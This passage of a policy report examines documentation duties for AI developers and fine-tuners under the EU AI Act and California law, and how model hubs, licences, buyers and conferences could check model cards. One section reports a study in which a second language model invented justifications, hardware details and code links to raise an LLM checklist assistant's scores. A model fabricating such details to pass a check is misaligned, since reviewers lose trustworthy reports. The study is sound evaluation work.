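The program also never reads the training data, so that researchers can use it with private data. It may record how large the dataset is and how the code handles it. For VetChat, a signed record could show that the developer trained the model on 30,000 examples for three hours and that it got a certain exam score, but not who wrote the examples or whether the advice in them was safe.

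## What have documentation duties on AI developers produced so far?

Several rules already require AI developers to document their models or their data. Developers have published more as a result, but much of it is vague, and most of the rules don't apply to people who fine-tune open models. The European Union has officials to enforce its detailed requirements, but those requirements cover almost no fine-tuners. California's rules do cover fine-tuners, though the state hasn't specifically assigned anyone to check what they publish.

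### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria cover far fewer models than Hugging Face hosts. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that compute threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

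The rules apply to the model's provider, which is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. Providers have four main duties:

- They must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data and energy use, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model a separate document about what it can do, its limits and its training data.
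- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template.

Providers of open models can be exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They also can't charge for the model, and the licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are already transparent. The architecture is, since anyone can read it from the model's files, but a fine-tuner can't see from the weights what the developer tested or where the model fails.

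The exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that a licence may include some reasonable safety restrictions and still count as open, but that nobody has defined which ones. A developer whose licence forbids many uses therefore can't be sure of qualifying for the exemption.

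Even exempt developers have to publish the training-data summary and have a copyright policy.

### Why the EU rules miss fine-tuners

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. They then have to document only the modification, including the new training data. That documentation is close to what users of a fine-tuned model need, but hardly any fine-tuners come near the threshold.

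Engineers usually estimate the computing needed for training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

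6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one person, takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸.

The threshold is 50,000 times higher than that. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the fine-tuner would need to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer, or five trillion, to reach it. If each of VetChat's 30,000 questions and answers is about 300 tokens long, the set has about nine million tokens. VetChat's developer would have to train on it more than half a million times before the EU required any documentation.

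Fine-tuners often can't find out how much computing the original developer used. In that case, according to Freshfields, another law firm, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is almost 7,000 times the computing used by the 100-million-token fine-tune.

The threshold measures how much training a modification takes, which is a weak indicator of its effect on the model. Merging two models or quantising one involves little or no training, so neither would meet the threshold. A developer can also weaken a model's safeguards with a small amount of data, as VetChat's developer did by accident.

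Orrick points out that the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat a modification that used much less compute as a new model. The guidelines also leave unclear whether several small modifications by the same developer are counted together. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act's meaning. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it says it aims to spare "the vast majority of developers" the burden.

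### Who documents a small modification?

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for documenting a modification below the threshold. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible for changes somebody else made, though there may be an exception if the modified model goes on the market under the modifier's own name. VetChat has its own name, so on that reading its developer could be responsible. The Commission seems unlikely to apply this exception to someone working alone, since the threshold would then protect very few people.

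Orrick suggests that providers contractually require customers to report any fine-tuning. This could work for a company with a few hundred paying customers, but the developer of an open model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it, and could lose the open-source exemption by adding such conditions to the licence. Probably nobody updates the documentation after fine-tuning. Orrick warns that outdated documentation could defeat the purpose of the transparency rules, because new data can give a model different biases and risks.

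### A year of duties without fines

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for a year large developers had no immediate reason to fear a penalty.

For most of that time, developers did not publish the training-data summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models. Mistral, a French developer, included a section on data in its technical documentation, but that section also fell far short of the template.

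Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made the first systematic search for these summaries. They used search engines and chatbots, and checked model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them. By January 2026 they had found four summaries, plus a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary.

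The team scored the five documents on up to 242 items, such as whether they gave the provider's name and contact details. Each item received 0, 0.5 or 1, and important items carried more weight. The team then combined the item scores into one score for transparency, meaning how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information was, and another for usefulness, meaning how easily people could find, understand and act on it.

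| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Four small or open projects had produced good summaries while the richest companies in the field had produced none, so the template was not too hard to fill in. Bria did have an easier task than some, because it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires relatively little information about that. In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

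These scores measure how well the developers filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues don't describe comparing any summary with the data behind it, so a developer who left out an embarrassing dataset could still have scored well. One evaluator did the scoring and another reviewed it. They recorded no disagreements, which is less reassuring than if the second had scored the summaries without seeing the first one's scores.

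Bielik is the most relevant of the five because its summary describes it as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration, used an optional field to say that the data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A user could learn from this what the fine-tuning had added. So a group without a large company's resources can document a fine-tune well, although SpeakLeash may be unusually committed to openness.

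SmolLM3 is a modified version of an earlier model, but its summary gave no details of that model. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure whether the law required those details, so they did not deduct any points. They recommend changing the template so that developers state at the top whether the model is new or modified, and link to the base model's summary.

### What changed when enforcement began

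In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still published no training data summaries. Summaries have since begun to appear. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement started. The model had been available since December 2025.

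Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin kept searching for public summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 7 August 2026) reported that the group had found 39 and thought another 20 models should have had one. By 2 December, the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones.

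The rise from five to 39 suggests that developers respond to the prospect of a penalty, much as trial sponsors often posted their results just before the deadline. But the number also rose partly because companies released many new models during those months and the group became better at finding summaries, which can be very hard to locate. OpenAI, for instance, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, notes that there is no official register, so finding out which developers have published summaries takes research.

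The group had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

All six A grades for transparency went to four European organisations: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta got more than a C+. Small open projects often train on public datasets that they can name, while large companies must consider competitors and copyright lawsuits.

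The group treats optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, and it chose the weights itself, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Its specific complaints are more persuasive than the grades. Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages they used. As of August, no developer had listed the websites its own crawler visited, although the template asks for the main ones.

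The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists types of site instead, including academic and patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". The owner of a pet forum could not tell from this list whether OpenAI had used the forum. The form also asks whether the company has commercial licences from rightsholders, and OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no".

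The summary does contain some definite information. OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and trained on data from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings. The model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one. OpenAI gave most of these answers by ticking a box or completing a narrow field, and gave most of its vague answers in free text. It has also made some progress on timing. It finished this summary the day before it released the model in the EU, whereas the summary for GPT-5.2 took more than seven months.

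### The Commission's first questions

The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and order changes. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The EU AI Office began enforcement with formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first of these to 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with copyright rules, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request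 and can then be fined solely for not responding.

That last step makes enforcement easier, because the Commission can penalise a company for not replying without first proving what was in its training data. The FDA's letters to trial sponsors also got quick results, but the FDA sent very few. The Commission wrote to dozens of companies within a month and has only a few hundred models to deal with.

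The number of summaries doubled between August and December. In August the Dublin group found only one Chinese company with a summary, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries. The letters may have contributed, but nobody has published a list of who received one, so it isn't possible to compare recipients with other companies.

The Commission may give the summaries' quality a lower priority than safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the template also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. If they can no longer find some of the information, they should state what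 is missing and explain why.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model can now report its provider through a special channel, which the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel wouldn't help the veterinary clinics much. They could complain about the company that trained VetChat's base model, but VetChat's developer is almost certainly not a provider and so has no duty to report.

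Better enforcement alone may not make the summaries useful. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare data disclosures to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The EU form is meant mainly for people with legal rights in the data, such as authors and photographers. It doesn't cover how the model performs or whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

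### California includes fine-tuning

California's AB 2013, a law on training data for generative AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no computing threshold and applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. It also applies to people who "substantially modify" a system. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version or update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and lists fine-tuning as an example.

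VetChat's developer therefore probably has a duty under California law, even if they live elsewhere and work alone. The law covers systems and services for the public, though, and a file of weights on a hub might not count as either until somebody runs it. The developer could also argue that the fine-tuning did not materially change the model, but that would be hard to defend for a chatbot advertised as good at veterinary questions.

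The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. An honest summary for VetChat would list the pet owners' forum as a source. The law does not require developers to disclose the base model, test results or safety behaviour, so it covers only one of the five things users most need to know.

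AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty or name an agency to enforce it. Lawyers expect that California's attorney general could use the state's general law against unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That law was written for businesses, and the attorney general seems unlikely to use it against someone who gives away a model for free. No one collects the summaries or compares them with the models on a hub.

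The first disclosures from large developers mostly described kinds of data, such as public web pages, material from partners and conversations with users, and seldom named particular datasets. The law requires only a "high-level summary", so this may be enough to comply. It also means the same company can use much the same phrases for the EU's more detailed form and California's looser one.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will, which the US Constitution restricts. This is a serious objection for a company that has spent heavily on choosing its data. It matters less for most fine-tuners, who have already given their model away and often have little to gain from hiding a dataset's name.

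The US government has also opposed state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the possible lawsuits and federal override give developers a reason to do the minimum and wait.

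### Model information in hospital software

US health regulators set more detailed requirements in a narrower area. Many hospitals use software that predicts, for example, which patients are likely to develop a dangerous infection. In December 2023 the US health department issued a rule for electronic health record systems that come with such tools. From 1 January 2025, developers of these systems had to let users see 31 pieces of information about each tool they supplied.

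The items include what the tool is for, uses to avoid, how well the training data represented different groups of patients, and how the tool performed in tests. For some items, such as testing on data from elsewhere, the developer could state that no information was available. These items are much closer to what a clinic would want to know about VetChat than the EU's or California's data summary.

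Health record systems also had to meet the rule to get federal certification, which developers want because hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid losing some Medicare payments. Approved bodies test each system before certifying it, but they check that it can display the information, not whether the tool is any good. A developer could publish poor test results and keep its certificate, just as a badly run trial can satisfy CONSORT.

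The rule applied fully only to tools that the record system's developer supplied. If a hospital bought a tool from another company or built its own, the record system had to have a place for the information, but its developer did not have to obtain it. Hospitals that modified a tool were in much the same position as fine-tuners, because only they knew what they had changed.

In December 2025, less than a year after the deadline, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. That left very little time to learn whether doctors used the information. The proposal also shows that a certification rule can fail even when developers comply, because the government that controls the certificate can drop the requirements.

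### Conference checklists

AI researchers have had documentation rules for longer than AI companies. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist for submitted papers and asked researchers to release the code for accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code in 2019, compared with about half the year before.

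This was a large effect for a conference policy that expected authors to share code but didn't require it. The policy may not explain all of it, because sharing code was already becoming more common in the field. Code is also easier to share than many of the details on medical checklists, since authors already have it and can add a link in seconds.

The checklist itself is harder to judge. Authors answered questions such as whether they had described their model clearly and reported how they chose its settings. Almost all said their description was clear, so reviewers could learn little from that answer. Only about a third of the reviewers who were asked found the checklist answers useful.

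NeurIPS later made the checklist part of the paper and began rejecting papers without it before review. Authors must justify their answers, and the conference tells them that an honest "no" alone is not a reason for rejection. In principle, this removes one incentive to exaggerate. EMNLP authors must also fill in a form, yet they still contradicted themselves fairly often.

In 2024 NeurIPS tested whether a language model could help authors with its paper checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports on the trial, which let authors submit a draft and get comments on their checklist answers before the deadline. Authors used the assistant for 234 papers. More than 70% of survey respondents found it useful, and a similar share expected to revise their paper or answers. They had volunteered, so they were probably keener than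 most authors, and an intention to revise is weaker evidence than an improved paper.

The researchers also tried to fool the assistant by replacing honest justifications with invented ones. It often assessed the answers more favorably, although the paper had not changed. An author who only wanted to pass could do the same instead of running the missing experiment.

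## Who could check fine-tuned models, and at what cost?

NeurIPS can reject a paper that has no checklist, but most people who fine-tune an open model never write a paper about it. To enforce a documentation rule on them, someone would need to control something they want.

Model hubs come closest to being able to check fine-tuned models, because nearly every fine-tuner uses one. By a rough estimate, Hugging Face would need 14 person-years to read the cards of all its models with more than 100 downloads. A large company could afford that, but checking whether the cards are accurate is harder.

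| Who could check | What they can withhold | What they ask for now | How an uploader can avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Hosting, search results, free storage | Lawful content that the uploader has the right to post | Use another hub or a personal website |
| Base-model developers | Permission to use the weights | Mostly that copies keep the licence and notices | Pick a base model with looser terms, or ignore the terms |
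| Buyers | A contract | Varies, but some public buyers ask for model cards | Give the model away |
| Funders | Money or computer time | Reports, and often a plan for sharing data | Pay for the training themselves |
| Conferences | Publication | A checklist with questions about released models | Never submit a paper |

### What Hugging Face requires

Hugging Face has binding rules for uploaders, but a model card is optional. Under the May 2026 version of its terms, quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, users are "solely responsible" for what they post and promise that they have the right to post it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary written by a language model, adds that users must take active steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts for violations.

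The developer of VetChat has a duty to reduce the risk of misuse but doesn't have to tell users what they did about it. Hugging Face could fix this by adding one compulsory question to the upload page.

The hosting platform has the technical means to check model cards. Its software already rejects a card with malformed metadata, such as a licence code that isn't on the official list, but it accepts a card with no licence at all.

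Hugging Face generally prefers to act after somebody complains. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature for flagging models that break its content guidelines. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company promises to step into conflicts between users and repository authors "only when necessary". A compulsory form for every uploader would be a large change from that approach and might send some uploaders elsewhere.

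### What a hub could withhold

Instead of refusing a fine-tuned model that has no safety information, a hub could show a message that visitors have to click past to read the model's card. Hugging Face already does this for models that uploaders tag as unsuitable for all audiences. But a programmer who downloads the model with a line of code would never see the message.

The hub can influence developers more through its search results. The veterinary clinics' programmer found VetChat by filtering the hub by task and size. If the hub left undocumented models out of those results unless a visitor asked for them, VetChat's developer would have a reason to write the card, and anyone with the link could still download the files.

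A hub could also use storage charges to encourage documentation. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* asks people who upload large models to make them as useful to the community as possible, and its *Changelog* announced in February 2026 that extra public storage starts at $12 per terabyte a month. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. If the hub charged for undocumented models at that rate, VetChat would cost its developer only 19 cents a month, while an account with a thousand quantised copies of that size would owe about $190. The charge would therefore put more pressure on people who upload in bulk than on a hobbyist with one model.

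Uploaders can respond to one site's restrictions by moving to another site. In 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

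That episode shows that a ban at one hub can fail when another hub will take the files. It is less clear that a documentation rule would drive users to another hub. Civitai's users were about to lose their models altogether, whereas a fine-tuner who dislikes a form can fill it in within minutes and keep their audience. The episode also shows that outside companies can influence what hubs allow, since Civitai acted when it risked losing its means of taking payments.

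### Licences from base-model developers

A company that releases a base model can attach conditions to its use, and some licences already require a little documentation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires people who release a fine-tuned version to begin its name with "Llama", which discloses the base model's family. Apache 2.0 requires people to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence requires fine-tuners to describe the new data or test the model's refusals.

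Developers could add such conditions, but fine-tuners could easily avoid them by choosing another base model. Chae and colleagues found that 286 of the 500 most-downloaded models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. A developer that demanded more paperwork than its competitors might lose the fine-tuners who make its models popular.

The conditions may also be hard to enforce in court. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which generally requires a human author, but a program computes a model's weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. A developer could instead argue that the user agreed to a contract, but American courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its own page, but someone who downloads a copy posted by a stranger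 may never have agreed to any terms.

Even a valid licence works only if the developer notices a violation, and most developers of open models can't see what people do with the files. Many fine-tuners already replace restrictive licences with looser ones.

Chae and colleagues nevertheless want licences to do more, because a model card can provide information but can't forbid a use or settle who is responsible for harm. They propose combining the card with an acceptable-use policy that sets limits and a licence that makes those limits binding.

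A model's usage policy, model card and licence often conflict. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models have an Apache licence that grants broad rights without those limits. A fine-tuner who reads only the card and the licence would reasonably conclude that the model has no usage limits.

Their proposed licence revises Apache 2.0 by attaching the acceptable-use policy, adding a section on data, and replacing the copyright notice with a model card. Since Apache requires people who pass on the work to keep its notices, the card would presumably have to accompany every copy. This would help with the stranger who uploaded a quantised VetChat without its card. But a licence can't ensure that a card is accurate, and the proposal depends on base-model developers giving up licences that fine-tuners like.

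### Buyers, funders and conferences

Buyers can insist on documentation before they sign a contract. In a December 2025 memo, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ask sellers of large language models for documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. A hospital or bank could do the same.

This gives them little power over a developer who isn't selling anything. If the clinics ask VetChat's developer for a better card, the developer loses no money by refusing. Buyers have more influence when a company sells them a product built on a free model. The company then has a reason to choose a well-documented model or test an undocumented one itself.

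Funders have a similar problem, because fine-tuning is cheap. VetChat's training data come to about nine million tokens. Under the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on them once takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁶) = 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A single data-centre processor performing 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 36 minutes, and anyone can rent one for a few dollars an hour, so nobody needs a grant to do this. A funder could still require model cards from the research groups it supports. The NIH's experience suggests this would work best if researchers had to cite the card in their next application.

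Conferences already ask authors some of the relevant questions. The 2024 NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), covers whether authors have documented any new models, credited existing ones and respected their licences, and described safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse.

Authors can overlook these questions. Forty papers went through the researchers' checking tool twice, and the answer authors most often changed between versions was the one on documentation of new material. Five authors switched from "not applicable" to "yes". They may have realised only then that the question covered something they were releasing, or they may have wanted a better assessment.

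### How much work checking would take

Since hubs have the widest reach, their staff would be the obvious people to check cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face in 2026, of which 97,940 (3.3%) had more than 100 downloads. Suppose a checker spends 15 minutes on each card, enough to look for five items and send one message, and works 1,750 hours a year. Checking the more popular models would take

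97,940 × 0.25 ÷ 1,750 = 14 person-years.

| What somebody checks | Models | Minutes each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with over 100 downloads | 97,940 | 15 | 14 |
| The same, as thoroughly as the student at *BMJ Open* | 97,940 | 87 | 81 |
| All models uploaded in 2025 | 1,145,805 | 15 | 164 |
| All public models | 2,942,466 | 15 | 420 |

If a person-year costs $100,000, an invented but plausible figure, the first row comes to $1.4 million and the last to $42 million.

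These totals cover all models, including base models, quantised copies and models trained from scratch, so checking only the fine-tuned ones would take less time. Nobody knows how much less, because so many uploaders don't name a base model. The hub could also check a model once and apply most of the result to its quantised copies.

The researchers took the download count from Hugging Face's programming interface and did not give the period it covers. The standard "downloads" figure covers only the last 30 days, according to the interface's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. Programmers have to request the all-time figure separately, as the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* shows. The 97,940 models therefore almost certainly had more than 100 downloads in a single month.

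That makes them more active than an all-time count of 100 would suggest, but it also means the list would change as other models passed the threshold in later months. The initial backlog would take 14 person-years to clear, and the hub would then need staff to check the new ones. If 3.3% of the models uploaded in 2025 eventually passed the threshold, checking a year's worth of them would take five to six person-years.

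Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, including automatic ones. A developer whose own test program loads a model four times a day could push it past 100 downloads in a month, while the chain of clinics might download VetChat once and use it to answer thousands of customers. A hub that chose which models to check only by their downloads would waste some effort on models that hardly anyone uses and miss some that affect many people.

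### What software can check

Automatic checks would cost much less. A program can test whether a field is empty, whether a named dataset exists and whether a link works. Bots can also suggest missing entries. Librarian Bots, a project on Hugging Face, has run a bot that searches a model card's text for the name of the base model. If the metadata lacks that name, the bot suggests adding it, and the model's owner decides whether to accept. This makes existing information easier to find, but the bot can't identify a base model that the developer never mentioned.

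Judging whether an answer is good enough takes a checker that can read more like a person. In the NeurIPS trial, Goldberg and colleagues gave GPT-4 each paper with the author's answer and justification for one checklist question at a time, and asked it to mark the answer as fine or in need of improvement.

GPT-4 gave every submission at least eight "needs improvement" marks out of 15, and gave more than half of them 12 or more. A hub that blocked uploads on this basis would block all of them. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy, often because GPT-4's feedback called for information that was already in the paper. In one case, GPT-4 treated a paper's discussion of "interpretability" as a sign that the research involved human subjects.

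GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, which would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Authors can also satisfy the checker by writing more, which a more capable model wouldn't necessarily prevent. When authors revised a justification between two submissions, they more than doubled its length over half the time. Fourteen authors planned to improve their justifications, while six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing to the paper. As with the ARRIVE form at *PLOS ONE*, some of the effort went into the form rather than the paper that readers see.

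Goldberg and colleagues tried to fool the assistant by having a second language model rewrite the justifications. The second model had three attempts, the same number as a real author, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases it invented a description of the computer hardware or a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

A stronger language model might catch an invented detail that contradicts the paper, but it would struggle to catch one that doesn't. A model card also usually comes with much less supporting material to check against than a paper does.

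The hub could test safety behaviour itself instead of relying on the card. Suppose a standard set of dangerous requests takes ten minutes to run on a processor that costs $3 an hour. Testing all 97,940 models would then cost about $49,000, a small fraction of the cost of having people read the cards. The real cost could be several times higher, because large models need more processors and somebody has to maintain the test. Many of the models produce images or labels and would need a different test or none. Even so, a hub would probably learn more about safety per dollar by testing models than by reading their cards.

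A standard test would probably not include questions about doses for dogs. Users could fill some of these gaps. Since February 2026, Hugging Face has let people submit their own evaluation results for somebody else's model and display them on the model's page. The clinics could publish their VetChat test results there if the hub had a suitable set of questions. But this depends on volunteers, who are more likely to test famous models than obscure ones.

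### Do better cards bring more downloads?

A hub would need less enforcement if good documentation made models more popular. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tested this with an experiment on 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

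The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022. It compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. It calculated the effect of the cards as the change in downloads for the first group minus the change for the second, which removes any trend that affected both.

After the 16 models in the second batch received new cards, their downloads rose by 29% (plausible range 11% to 48%), while the comparison models showed no clear change. The first batch was larger, with 26 models, but showed no benefit. Its downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards.

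Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. Chance explains the difference at least as well, and could also have produced some of the 29%.

Even if the effect is real, it comes from long cards that an expert wrote for models people were already using. A hobbyist filling in a compulsory form might not get the same result. More downloads also don't mean that users made better choices, since a clear example of how to run a model could attract people who never read about its limits.

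The other evidence comes from *Learning From the Best*, which compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face, using data from February 2026. The top tenth by monthly downloads had a median card length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. The gap was about the same when the researchers ranked models by likes.

They also trained a program to predict popularity from 26 features of a model's page and files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Card length was the most informative feature, but when the researchers shuffled the lengths at random, the 86% figure fell by only 3.5 percentage points, so most of the program's success came from other features.

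The researchers acknowledge that none of this shows that writing a longer card makes a model popular. A developer whose model becomes popular gets questions from users and has a reason to expand the card. Well-known companies also attract downloads because of their names, and they have staff to write documentation. The researchers didn't account for a developer's reputation in detail. They also left out models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed their earlier filters for age and size, so the results provide little evidence about the hundreds of thousands of models that almost nobody has noticed.

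Popular cards had more sample code and more links to papers and to code on GitHub, but a safety rule would target other features. The researchers did not measure whether a card described risks, although they found sections on risks in 12 of 18 popular cards they read. These findings would encourage a developer who wanted more downloads to add a working example, which takes less effort than a refusal test and can't reveal anything embarrassing.

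### The dispute over burden

Opponents of a compulsory rule worry first about hobbyists. If everybody who uploaded a model in 2025 had spent 40 minutes on a card, as the Hugging Face employee did, the work would have taken about 436 person-years, much of it spent on test uploads and models that nobody else ever ran. Writing the card would take VetChat's developer slightly longer than one pass through the training data. Some people would stop sharing their models, so users would lose useful models as well as bad ones.

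A threshold based on use would remove most of this burden. If only the 3.3% of models with more than 100 monthly downloads needed a detailed card, the total would fall to about 15 person-years a year. The work would also be concentrated on the most used models. In *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, 50 accounts and organisations were responsible for 80% of all downloads. This threshold could also apply to VetChat, unlike the EU's, which depends on computing power.

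Under a use-based rule, people will already have downloaded a model a hundred times before its developer has to document it. The hub would have to warn the developer and then withhold something, such as a place in search results. Uploaders could also stay below the limit by splitting downloads among several copies. The hub could add up the downloads of related models, but it would need the base-model field to find them, and developers would then have a reason to leave that field blank. The hub could avoid this by requiring every developer to name the base model at upload, and requiring the rest of the documentation only for popular models.

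Software can reduce the work further by automatically filling in fields, but only for things it can measure. Liang and colleagues found that only 2% of model cards had a section on environmental impact, and that training tools had apparently written 85% of those sections.

Another objection is that compulsory disclosure becomes an empty formality. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled developers, who can make better use of them than ordinary consumers can. This is only partly reassuring, because many people who download open models have no expertise in safety, and the medical researchers who complied only in form were also writing for expert readers.

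Chae and colleagues' template is a better answer because it asks for fewer items and makes them concrete. Developers would state which other models influenced theirs, including any that generated its training data, and describe how their model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. A broad warning that the model "may generate harmful content" would not be enough. However, the template makes standard safety scores optional, even though scores on the same test from before and after fine-tuning would be among the most useful things a developer could report.

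The objection about evasion is the hardest to answer. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to help with fraud can lie on the form, use another hub or share the files privately, so a rule would mainly burden honest people. Chae and colleagues accept that legal enforcement is difficult and suggest warnings before downloads, user reports, rewards for well-documented models, and removal of repeatedly misused models. These measures might make misuse less convenient, but a determined person could avoid all of them.

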